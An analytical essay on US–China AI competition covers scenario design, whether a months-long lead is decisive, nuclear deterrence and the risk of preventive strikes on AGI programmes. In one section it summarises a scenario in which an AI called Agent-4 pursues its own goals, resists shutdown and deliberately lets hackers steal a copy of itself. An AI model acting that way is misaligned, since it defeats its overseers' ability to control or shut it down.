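Anthropic's commercial interest in tighter export controls affects the design of its scenarios as well as their tone. The company also wants Washington to help stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models and to promote exports of American AI, which would protect its models from imitation and widen its market. The good scenario follows when Washington acts along these lines, and the bad one when it doesn't. Washington never adopts the measures and sees them fail in either scenario, for example because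 China develops a better chip industry than expected. Anthropic mentions that worry and says there is little evidence for it. That may be right, but the scenarios can't test the policies because the policies succeed whenever Washington adopts them.

### China's strategy as an axis

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman came closer to a matched design in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which the website Kritik Bakis reposted as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, brilliant at some tasks and poor at others; whether breakthroughs are easy to copy; and whether China is racing for the frontier or mainly intends to imitate and deploy what others invent.

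Three questions with two possible answers each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. Each world differs from three others in a single answer, so there are 8 × 3 ÷ 2 = 12 matched pairs. Superintelligence is within reach in four of the worlds.

| World | Copying | China | What Washington might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Hard | Racing | Consider a crash programme like the Manhattan Project and tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them |
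| Two | Hard | Not racing | Develop AI at a more measured pace, guard its lead and give allies secure access |
| Three | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier while strengthening cyber, biological and military defences |
| Four | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to block others or to build up defences, and compete for customers abroad |

Worlds One and Two differ only in China's strategy, and the case for a crash programme disappears in World Two. Worlds One and Three differ only in how easy copying is, and export controls lose much of their value in World Three. The controls would be almost useless if China had its own supply of good chips, but could still slow China down if it was catching up through theft or distillation.

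The leader's identity is not one of the three questions. In World One, either the United States or China could reach superintelligence first. Sullivan and Feldman discuss whether the United States, if it won, should stop others from following. About a Chinese win, they say only that the United States would need to be ready to manage and mitigate the harms. In Worlds Two and Four, China isn't racing, so the United States is the expected leader. Adding the leader's identity as a fourth question would give 16 worlds. A few of these, such as those where China comes first without racing, would need a special explanation.

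The essay acknowledges that the answers also affect one another. China is more likely to race if it thinks AI is advancing quickly and will be hard to copy. If the United States reached superintelligence in World Two, China would probably start racing at once, which would turn World Two into World One. A matched pair of scenarios may therefore differ in only one answer at the start but not later.

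### Leadership as a result

Brannen's *AI Global Scenario-Planning* describes four futures that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team explored for the next two years. These futures depend on computing capacity and AI adoption. DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI's Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race* explains that the original diagram's axes measure both from the American side, and that China comes out ahead in two of the four futures.

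The United States does well on both in America's AI Century and badly on both in Global AI with Chinese Characteristics, where looser export controls, Chinese breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown put China ahead in chips, models and adoption. In The US Standard, American data-centre construction slows, but customers abroad still prefer American companies because they trust them more. In China's AI+ World, American computing capacity keeps growing, but more and more countries choose cheaper Chinese systems that they can adapt.

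OpenAI's set includes scenarios in which China leads, which Anthropic's leaves out. But it treats leadership as the result of computing power and adoption, and covers little of what the leader does with it. Brazil's planners could use it to judge who is likely to lead, by watching China's progress on chips and each country's market share abroad and adoption at home. It would not help them judge whether a Chinese leader in AI would treat Brazil better or worse than an American one.

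It does describe two different ways for China to get ahead, which helps with Wack's objection that a variable never changes alone. If China led in chips, models and adoption, it could cut customers off from the best technology. If China led only in adoption, while the United States had more computing power, its customers could switch to an American supplier. Planners could write a separate matched comparison for each case.

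All these scenario sets are written from Washington's point of view, and readers elsewhere may rank the futures differently. The blogger who republished Brannen's piece with a commentary from a Chinese strategic perspective calls China's AI+ World the soundest bet for China and gives it a 40% chance. The figure is one person's guess, but the commentary shows that a scenario one country treats as a warning can appeal to another as a plan. None of the sets includes a scenario in which a neutral state such as India is the first to build advanced AI.

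### Variations on AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it builds increasingly capable AI. The story has two endings, one where development slows down and one where the race continues. Both start from the same company, Chinese rival and AI, so comparing them isolates the effect of the decision to slow down in the story. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who leads, because the leader at the fork is American in both.

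AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) presents a variant with two main changes. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, and its AI, Agent-4, which has developed goals of its own, resists being shut down. The author leaves the timeline unchanged because changing too many variables at once "would muddy the analysis". Matched scenarios rest on the same reasoning, but the variant follows it only in part, since the author also makes AI slightly easier to align with human intentions, the US government more competent, and AI better at persuasion.

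The author attributes most of the divergence from the original to the two main changes. This may be correct, but a single story can't confirm it. Testing the five changes separately would take five more stories with one change each, and testing every combination would take 32 stories (2⁵), including the original. At the variant's length of about 6,000 words, the full set would total about 192,000 words. Few readers would finish it, which is one reason writers of detailed scenarios change several things at once.

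The leader also changes during the variant. At the start of 2027 the Chinese company DeepCent is more than six months behind. Chinese hackers steal one American model, and later Agent-4 deliberately lets them steal a copy of itself. The US government then shuts down Agent-4, and by November China is ahead. Because OpenBrain was the first to build a superhuman AI researcher, a planner would classify this scenario under the United States if sorting by first actor, but under China if sorting by who leads in November. A matched set therefore needs a date for identifying the leader as well as a threshold.

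### What a matched set would hold constant

A writer could build a matched pair by swapping the two countries in The New '90s. China would have AGI more than a year before anyone else, its government would control development, the technology would still favour attackers, and both societies would cope with the disruption. The writer would then track the same outcomes in both versions, such as military power, economic growth, civil liberties and other countries' access to AI.

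The two versions would also need a plausible common history, which is harder. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. An American lead in 2028 would require little more than present trends continuing, whereas a one-year Chinese lead would require a large departure from them. A writer could avoid this problem by supposing that a laboratory in either Hangzhou or San Francisco happens to discover a training method that needs few chips, with everything before the discovery the same in both versions. The comparison would then apply only to worlds in which advanced AI needs few chips, where rivals might copy the method quickly and the lead might not last.

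A more basic objection is that some factors can't be separated from the actor. Experts consulted for Pavel and colleagues' 2023 study expected the United States to produce more breakthroughs and China to be better at integrating existing technology into its workflows and weapons. JPMorganChase describes a similar difference in strategy, with the United States concentrating on the most advanced models and China on rapid adoption, cheap open models and exports. If a scenario gave China American institutions, companies and strategy, changing the leader would make no difference, because the writer would have removed what distinguishes the two countries.

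Statisticians handle a similar problem by distinguishing confounders from mediators. In a set of scenarios, a confounder is a factor that changes along with the leader although the leader doesn't cause the change. A mediator is a step by which the leader's identity produces its effects. The writer should hold confounders constant and let mediators vary. Every version should therefore make the same assumption about whether AGI inherently favours authoritarian rule, which is a confounder. Whether the leading government uses AGI to censor its critics is a mediator, since it depends on which government leads. The causes of American unrest need to be treated separately, because unemployment from automation could occur under any leader, but a disinformation campaign that only a Chinese lead made possible would be an effect of that lead.

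Some traits that seem to come with an actor can also change. Chinese laboratories have a reputation for publishing their model weights, but Anthropic observes that they now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. Brazil's planners could therefore write two scenarios in which China leads, one with open weights and one without, and two more in which the United States leads. If Brazil did well in both scenarios with open weights and badly in both without, its government should worry less about the supplier's nationality and make sure that it can keep running the models if the supplier cuts it off.

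## Is being first worth enough for the leader's identity to matter?

The leader's identity matters to a planner only if the leader can use its lead before others catch up. Suppose the laboratory in Hangzhou discovers its cheap training method six weeks before one in San Francisco does. Brazil would face much the same suppliers and prices if the order were reversed. Some strategists think a lead of a few months could let its holder dominate everyone else permanently, in which case hardly anything matters more than who has it. Others think the holder would just have better software for those few months.

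### The argument for a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). By his definition, an actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma's RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, 2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give its owner such an advantage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the possibility seriously but oppose racing for such an advantage, because a country that races may lose, start a war or lose control of its own AI.

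The argument begins with AI that does AI research. Once systems match human researchers, a laboratory can run huge numbers of copies to help build better systems, which then do the research faster. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents now do.

The next premise is that the leader can turn this research into weapons quickly. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with equipment 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would produce a gap of that size, but a lead of seven months would produce a gap of only about six years.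 Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be decisive, but only if AI improves much faster than this, or if superhuman hacking can shut down a rival's forces without any new equipment.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the argument must also hold for rivals that have them. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. The argument also depends on rivals neither copying the technology nor attacking the leader's programme in time. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without a Chinese preventive war, and then intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost. Finally, the leader must be willing to use its advantage.

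The case for a decisive advantage rests on five premises: accelerating research, rapid conversion into weapons, the defeat of nuclear deterrents, rivals who can neither copy nor attack in time, and a leader willing to act. If a planner gave each premise an illustrative 70% chance, assuming the previous ones held, the chance of a decisive advantage would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Someone can therefore find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion, though no defence ministry would ignore a 17% chance of defeat.

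### From months to multiples

How far a lead of a few months puts the leader ahead depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose capability doubles at regular intervals and the follower repeats the leader's progress after a fixed lag. The leader is then ahead by however much it improved during that lag:

gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the follower is four months behind and capability doubles every four months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 (2^(4/4)). If capability doubles every month, the same lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 16 (2^(4/1)). Sytsma uses estimates that improvements in AI software are equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, and that automated AI research might shorten this to one or two months.

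| Lag | Doubling every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average for China) | 2.2 | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 13 months (the Institute for Progress's estimate without copying) | 4.5 | 9.5 | 91 | 8,192 |

The capability gap can therefore grow even if the follower never falls further behind in months. For example, a leader might automate its research today and start doubling its capability every month, while a rival at half its level still needs four months per doubling. After four months, the leader would be 16 times as capable as it is today, and the rival would have reached the leader's present level. If the rival then automated its research and also doubled its capability every month, the leader would remain 16 times as capable as the rival. But if the leader hit a ceiling at that point, the rival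 would catch up in another four months.

The formula applies to anything that doubles, such as effective computing power or the length of the tasks a model can finish, but a 16-fold lead in one of these is not a 16-fold lead in military or economic strength. Suppose both countries' economies grow by 30% a year once they have AGI, which is within the range Aschenbrenner considers plausible. A country that starts four months earlier would be only about 9% richer as a result (1.3^(4/12) ≈ 1.09), even if its AI were 16 times as capable.

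A lead measured in months can also understate the leader's advantage, because a small difference in capability can determine who is able to complete an all-or-nothing task. Kimi K3 was only months behind the best American models, but in the government tests it never completed the browser attacks that those models often did.

### Catching up before the lead pays

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues from historical cases that even gradual progress could give one project a decisive advantage. He is responding to the many people who doubt that one project could leave the rest of the world behind, because technology rarely advances in sudden jumps. He describes his case as at best one argument among many.

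A follower knows that the goal is achievable, can hire people who worked on it, and can avoid the leader's dead ends. It can also steal the leader's work. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily take their key algorithms, or even the weights of a finished AGI. Stealing the weights would immediately end the leader's advantage in model quality, but the thief would still need chips to run the model. With a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, roughly the ratio the Institute for Progress estimates, it could run only a sixteenth as many copies.

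Distillation is easier to prevent, since a rival cannot train on the outputs of a model that its owner keeps in-house. But the owner then earns nothing from selling the model, and its government gets no economic benefit from a system that only the laboratory uses. The leader may have to choose between selling its best model and protecting its lead.

A leader that adopts slowly can even fall behind a follower. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. If the leader took 36 months to turn an AI-designed interceptor into working batteries, a follower that got the design four months later but took only 24 months would have its batteries first. It would be eight months ahead, even though the design dates would suggest it was behind.

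Physical bottlenecks slow everyone down, but they do not necessarily help the follower. According to the estimates that Sytsma uses, a chip factory takes between two and a half and six and a half years to build, and a data centre between just over one and five and a half years, so a lead of a few months is short by comparison. However, if the leader earns more from AI, it can spend more on scarce chips and power, and use them to stay ahead. A short lead is most likely to give an advantage in hacking, which needs much less construction. Even there, rivals can disconnect or repair their systems once they notice the attacks.

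### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

A nuclear-armed follower can remain dangerous without matching the leader, as long as a few of its weapons can survive an attack and reach their targets. Aschenbrenner argues for missile defence by citing Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which, by his count, Israel and its partners stopped 99% of 300 missiles. That was a great success against conventional missiles, but at the same rate three nuclear warheads would have got through. A 95% chance of stopping all 300 would require about a 99.98% chance of stopping each one, assuming failures are independent. Nobody could test such a defence under realistic conditions before relying on it.

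James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A threatened state could, for example, build decoys, add submarines or give commanders authority to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Some of these measures would make an accidental war more likely, but they would also make a disarming attack extremely risky.

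Rendall and colleagues are less confident. They suggest that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to rule the possibility out, but it gives little reason to assume that a leader would dare to try, since its officials would also be guessing, with their own cities at risk. It also applies only to superintelligence. If the leader's AI merely matched human experts, nuclear deterrence would probably hold, and the leader's identity would matter more for trade, espionage and influence than for survival.

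### When a lead feeds on itself

Economic dominance would not require anyone to disarm a nuclear power. Sytsma models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, its use across the economy and their hardware. The gaps shrink as knowledge spreads and the follower adopts the technology. But using AI also produces experience that improves it, and better AI is worth using more widely. When hardware is plentiful and knowledge does spread, the leader pulls away if

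β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

Here β measures how strongly wider use improves quality, and ρ measures how strongly better quality increases use. The two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise fade. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both gaps fade at 0.2 a year. The lead grows because βρ is 0.81, which is greater than the product of the λs, 0.04. In another, AI progress has stalled, so β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both gaps fade at 0.25 a year. The follower catches up because βρ is 0.005, which is less than the product of the λs, 0.0625.

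Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made this more common. When capital moved quickly, the share rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with 24 months. But about a fifth of the runs returned to parity whatever the head start. In the model, the length of the head start mostly affects how extreme the outcome is, while the feedback determines whether the leader and follower converge or diverge.

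These shares depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the strength of self-reinforcing AI progress evenly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, so about 62% of the runs assumed from the start that a lead in quality reinforces itself. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and works reliably. Even with self-reinforcing progress, the runs that reached a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to do so. That is long enough for a war or a treaty, and the model includes neither.

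A three-month lead can matter more than a two-year lead if only the shorter one sets off this kind of feedback, so planners cannot tell from the length of a lead alone whether the leader's identity matters.

### Five mechanisms and five races

In its study, CNAS identifies five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. It treats each as complicated and limited, partly to bring some realism to a debate that often becomes fantastical.

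Several factors limit the gains from being first. Economic growth depends on whether businesses adopt the technology and whether electricity, land and regulation keep up. Influence over information depends on whose systems people use, so a follower with a cheap and popular model could gain more than a leader with an expensive one. Military gains depend on production, training and the enemy's response, but they could come before superintelligence. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI considers AI already capable enough to begin disrupting international stability.

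Loss of control and political effects could both weaken the leader. A system that escaped control might do its first damage in its developer's own country, and unemployment might rise there first too. CNAS accordingly writes of states gaining or losing power as AGI develops. A scenario that gives the first actor all the benefits but spreads the harm evenly assumes an advantage for the leader.

The contest also has more than one finishing line. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND study, adopts a division into five races from earlier work by Colin Kahl, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd:

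- developing AGI
- adopting AI throughout the economy
- dominating the global market for AI systems and infrastructure
- using AI for military and intelligence purposes
- avoiding a race to the bottom in safety that ends in a large-scale disaster

Different countries could win different races. The United States could be the first to develop AGI, for example, while China adopts it faster and sells more of it abroad. Safety is a race only in a loose sense, because a large enough disaster would harm careful countries as well as careless ones.

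This division is hard to reconcile with President Trump's view, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The technology analyst Paul Triolo complains in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in the Cairo Review, that policymakers and most think tanks in Washington have adopted this winner-takes-all thinking. If the races have separate winners, a planner has to name a leader for each. Brazil's planners would care most about the market for AI systems, while Taiwan's would care more about military use.

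Jackson uses the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's image of a sprint to advanced AI followed by a marathon to put it to use. Success in the marathon depends on the benefit left after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose the winner of the sprint gains 10 units of benefit a year but loses 6 to these harms, while a follower that starts two years later also gains 10 but loses only 3. Four years after the leader starts, it has accumulated 16 units and the follower 14, but a year later the follower is ahead by 21 to 20.

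The example assumes that the leader lets the marathon take place. Jackson deliberately studies futures between abundance and catastrophe, in which nobody gains the power to stop a competitor. If the sprint gave its winner a decisive strategic advantage, the follower might never have time to benefit from its better safety record.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those 49 months, only the United States had this revolutionary weapon, which makes the period the most natural historical test of what being first is worth.

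The United States gained some benefit from its nuclear monopoly. Two bombs helped to end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much they contributed compared with the Soviet declaration of war. The bomb also reassured Western European governments when the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and the Soviet army remained large. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, Washington moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, even though those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union never tried to shoot down the planes supplying West Berlin, perhaps partly because it feared the bomb.

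The American atomic monopoly did not give Washington control over Soviet policy. Moscow tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and blockaded Berlin for almost a year. Washington also could not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. In July 1949, American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The first Soviet device closely followed an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given to Soviet intelligence.

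Part of the explanation is that the monopoly gave the United States less power than it seemed to. The country had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948, none of them assembled and ready to use. An attack would have killed enormous numbers of people but might not have stopped the Soviet army from occupying Western Europe.

Advanced AI differs from the bomb in ways that could make a lead more valuable. AI could speed up the research that improves it, whereas atomic bombs did not help physicists design better ones. A government can also use AI every day to run factories, break into networks or advise ministers, while the bomb was useful mainly as a threat. As soon as a laboratory has a model, it can run a million copies if it has enough chips, but scarce fissile material limited the number of bombs a country could build.

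Other differences favour the follower in AI. Fuchs's information saved Soviet scientists time, but they still needed uranium, reactors and a plutonium plant, whereas someone who stole a model's weights could run it immediately on existing chips. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack in 1948, but China now has hundreds. The American nuclear monopoly also lasted several times longer than either superpower's likely lead in AI, on present estimates. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) argues that AGI will probably follow the path of other technologies that do not work by physical force, and that strategists should look to earlier information technologies for lessons. That comparison suggests that AGI would spread gradually and have many users, although no earlier information technology could do its own research.

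No other country has held a nuclear monopoly, so there is also no case to compare with the American one. Nobody knows what Stalin would have done with 50 bombs while the United States had none. We therefore can't tell whether the United States gained so little from its monopoly because the arsenal was small or because Truman was unwilling to start another war. If the arsenal was too small, another government might have gained no more from it, but if Truman's restraint was the reason, then who came first mattered a great deal, even though the American lead changed less than many people had expected.

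## What changes when an adversary is first?

Soviet planners in 1946 could not know that Truman would hold back, so they had to plan for what the bomb allowed him to do. Any government behind an adversary in AI would have the same problem, but its options would depend much more on which side it was on.

Planners can examine the difference by running one scenario twice, keeping everything the same until a laboratory discovers the cheap training method. In the Hangzhou case, the Chinese laboratory discovers it, and China has AGI seven months before the United States. In the San Francisco case, the American laboratory does, and the United States leads by the same margin. The San Francisco case is easy to imagine because China already trails by about seven months on Epoch AI's average. The Hangzhou case requires a surprise, but TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of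 AGI* quotes Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study, as warning that China could make a "surprise technological breakthrough".

### One lead, seen from two capitals

A government knows roughly what it would do with AGI, but has to guess what an adversary would do. The adversary's intentions may be hostile or unknown. Unknown intentions are harder to plan for, because overreacting could create the hostility the government feared. The guess isn't much easier when a private company develops the AGI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities Google DeepMind demonstrated with AlphaGo, its Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power. Anthropic makes the same assumption about Chinese laboratories and the Communist Party, so the American and Chinese governments would probably each treat a breakthrough by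 the other country's companies as the other government's.

Planners must also estimate how long the adversary needs before it can use its lead, which differs for each kind of harm. Suppose that in the Hangzhou case China could launch much better cyberattacks after two months and field new missile defences after 30. The United States would have its own AGI after seven months, which would leave 23 months to find a way to counter the missile defences. Only precautions it had taken before the end of the second month would help against the cyberattacks.

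The government that is behind can try to catch up, steal the technology, bargain, harden its defences or attack. These options would not be equally easy for Washington and Beijing.

| Response | Washington behind China | Beijing behind the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catch up | Has more chips than the leader, so could scale up the method quickly once it understood it | Has fewer chips, so a method that needs few would help it most |
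| Steal or copy | Could download the model if the laboratory published the weights; has little recent practice in stealing technology | Has experience with distillation, but cannot distil a model that its owner keeps in-house |
| Bargain | Could offer to relax export controls on chips | Could offer rare earths, which American industry needs |
| Harden defences | Could repair software, back up systems and disperse data centres | Could do the same |
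| Attack | Has many long-range conventional weapons, but would risk nuclear war | Has few conventional means of reaching the American mainland, and would also risk nuclear war |

The fear and the risk of nuclear war are similar whether the United States or China leads, but the trailing country's means differ. A seven-month lead may therefore be more valuable to one country than to the other. If the United States had more chips than China, it might close a seven-month gap sooner than China could.

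### From the race to two AGIs

CNAS divides the contest into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The division is useful because a response that makes sense in one phase may be useless or dangerous in the next.

While both states are still pursuing AGI, the one behind has the most time and the least reason to take risks. Several of CNAS's nine recommendations to Washington suit this phase. CNAS advises the United States to divide its investments between near-term and long-term AI, keep American resources and technology from helping Chinese developers, and put AGI on the agenda of talks with China and with allies. It also recommends finding a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Beijing needs similar information but would find it harder to get, because American laboratories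 often keep their best models in-house for months.

Once one state is close to building advanced AI, its rival has to decide whether to let it finish. CNAS advises Washington to rehearse this decision in an exercise, to work out when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI programme. The study's discussion of air strikes drew more attention than this proposal. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented it as a plan to bomb the competition. Stokes includes missiles and bombs among the options, but TechRadar quotes him calling them the "most dangerous", with the greatest risk of escalation. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Rehearsing the decision is different from recommending an attack, though a rival may not see it that way.

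The passages Wilkins quotes refer to a "laggard state" and a "leading state", not to the United States and China. Beijing could therefore apply the same reasoning in the San Francisco case, and TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times answered the CNAS study with an editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The editorial warns that the global digital order will collapse once a government can label another country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. It doesn't discuss what Beijing should do if an American company were about to finish an AGI.

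Once a state has AGI, an attack can achieve less, because the developer can store copies of the weights in many places and its researchers still know how they built the system. For this phase, CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. This is the only one of the nine recommendations that assumes China succeeds. In the San Francisco case, Beijing would have the same reason to steal from the United States, and Washington would call the theft a hostile act.

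Once both sides have AGI, neither has a monopoly, although one may still be well ahead. CNAS's remaining recommendations are that the United States limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure, offer other countries alternatives compatible with democracy, and cushion AGI's effects on society at home. The United States would have reason to do all this regardless of who got AGI first.

CNAS acknowledges that the phases could blur. The two governments might then disagree about which phase they were in. If the Hangzhou laboratory finished its system in March but American intelligence thought it needed six more months, American officials might still be debating in April how to prevent a Chinese AGI. If they ordered a strike then, they would start a war with a state that already had AGI.

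In RAND's collection on the AGI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of such ambiguity is the main danger, and that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage objects that speed is dangerous because it makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, which a government afraid of sabotage has good reason to avoid.

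### When would a state attack?

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, when the rival is not about to attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework for judging when AGI might provoke one. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the framework's four variables from the paper's later RAND version.

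The expected shift in the balance of power is one factor in whether the state that is behind attacks. Its leaders have more reason to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, expect the change to be rapid, and think the first state to adopt AGI will stay ahead. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, they can hope to catch up instead.

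Another variable is how well an attack or other preventive measure would work. A programme that needs a few enormous data centres is easier to disrupt than one that can train its models in many places. In the Hangzhou case, the efficient training method would make an American attack less effective because China could move the work to smaller sites. A delay also helps little unless the attacker can use it. An attack that delayed the leader by four months would reduce a seven-month lead to three, provided the attacker's laboratories kept working during the war that followed.

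Burdette and Demelash also consider the costs of prevention and whether leaders believe conflict with the rival is inevitable, where conflict means either war or excessive demands from a rival that has become stronger. Which country is ahead affects this belief most directly. The British and French governments would have little reason to expect an American AGI to lead to war with them, however large the American lead.

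A simple calculation shows how the variables combine. Let L be what a state would lose if its rival used its new power against it, p the chance of that happening, e the chance that an attack would prevent it, and C the cost of the attack, including retaliation. Attacking then looks better than waiting if

p × e × L > C

Suppose L is 100, C is 40 and an attack has a 50% chance of working. The state would have to be more than 80% sure of being harmed before an attack looked worthwhile (40 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 0.8). If the attack would lead to a nuclear war as bad as the harm, C would be 100 and even certainty of harm would not make an attack worthwhile. If C were only 5 for covert sabotage, any chance of harm above 10% would be enough.

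Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. They keep this finding in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

The same calculation suggests one possible reason. A leader that already has AGI may lose less from parity than a follower would lose from domination, so let L be 50. But if the leader's AI raises the chance of a successful attack to 80% and cuts the cost to 20, an attack looks worthwhile to the leader once the chance of harm exceeds 50% (20 ÷ (0.8 × 50) = 0.5). The follower's threshold is 80%.

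In the Hangzhou case, the greater danger of an attack may therefore come from Beijing, just as the United States is about to catch up. American planners need an exercise in which China threatens American data centres during its seven-month monopoly, as well as one on whether Washington would attack. In the San Francisco case, Chinese planners have the same worry about Washington.

Research on nuclear programmes gives this some support. *Unfair fights*, which extends earlier models of how bargaining breaks down into war, finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides start out with very unequal power. In its model, a rising state that catches up with and overtakes its rival is not a particular problem. The United States and China are fairly evenly matched today, which would make an attack less likely, but a monopoly on AGI could make them much less equal.

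The judgement that war is unlikely comes from reasoning about scenarios, since there are no past cases to count. It also depends on what leaders believe. Even if AGI could not bring a decisive advantage, a government might act on the belief that it could.

### Who attacked nuclear programmes?

Governments have faced a similar decision about nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes the following cases, some of which took place during wars begun for other reasons.

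| Target | Attackers | States that considered attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's heavy-water plant in occupied Norway | Britain and its allies, 1942–44 | – |
| Iraq | Iran, 1980; Israel, 1981; United States, 1991 and 1993; United States and Britain, 1998 | – |
| Iran | Iraq, from 1984 | Israel and the United States |
| Syria | Israel, 2007 | – |
| Israel | Iraq, 1991 (missed) | Egypt, 1967; Libya, after 1981 |
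| China | – | United States, early 1960s; Soviet Union, 1969 |
| Pakistan | – | India, 1982, 1984 and 1986–87 |
| India | – | Pakistan, 1984 |
| South Africa | – | Soviet Union, 1970s |
| North Korea | – | South Korea, 1991; United States, 1994 |

Fuhrmann wrote before June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

Hostility did predict which programmes were at risk. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested this statistically on attacks and serious plans for attack between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking a country's nuclear programme if they had a history of violent conflict with that country, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. Fuhrmann adds that Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone partly because the two countries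 had not fought a major war, and he calls an American attack on Britain's programme in the early 1950s unthinkable.

The Soviet Union's plans against China show the risk of treating alliances and rivalries as fixed. The two countries became allies in 1950, and Soviet experts helped start the Chinese nuclear programme. By 1969 their soldiers were fighting on the border, and Moscow was considering an attack on that programme.

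Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states. Yet Fuhrmann's chapter reports that military risks helped dissuade the United States from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities, and that Indian officials feared condemnation if they struck Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. This may be because Fuhrmann and Kreps counted serious planning as well as actual attacks, and such risks might stop a government from attacking without stopping it from planning. Indira Gandhi, for example, approved a strike on Pakistan and then called it off at the last minute.

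The United States and China fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and their interests diverge today. Only China meets the further condition of being highly autocratic. On this evidence alone, an American attack on a Chinese AGI programme would be somewhat more likely than a Chinese attack on an American one. American planners tend to worry about Chinese aggression, so they might overlook this result unless they analysed both cases.

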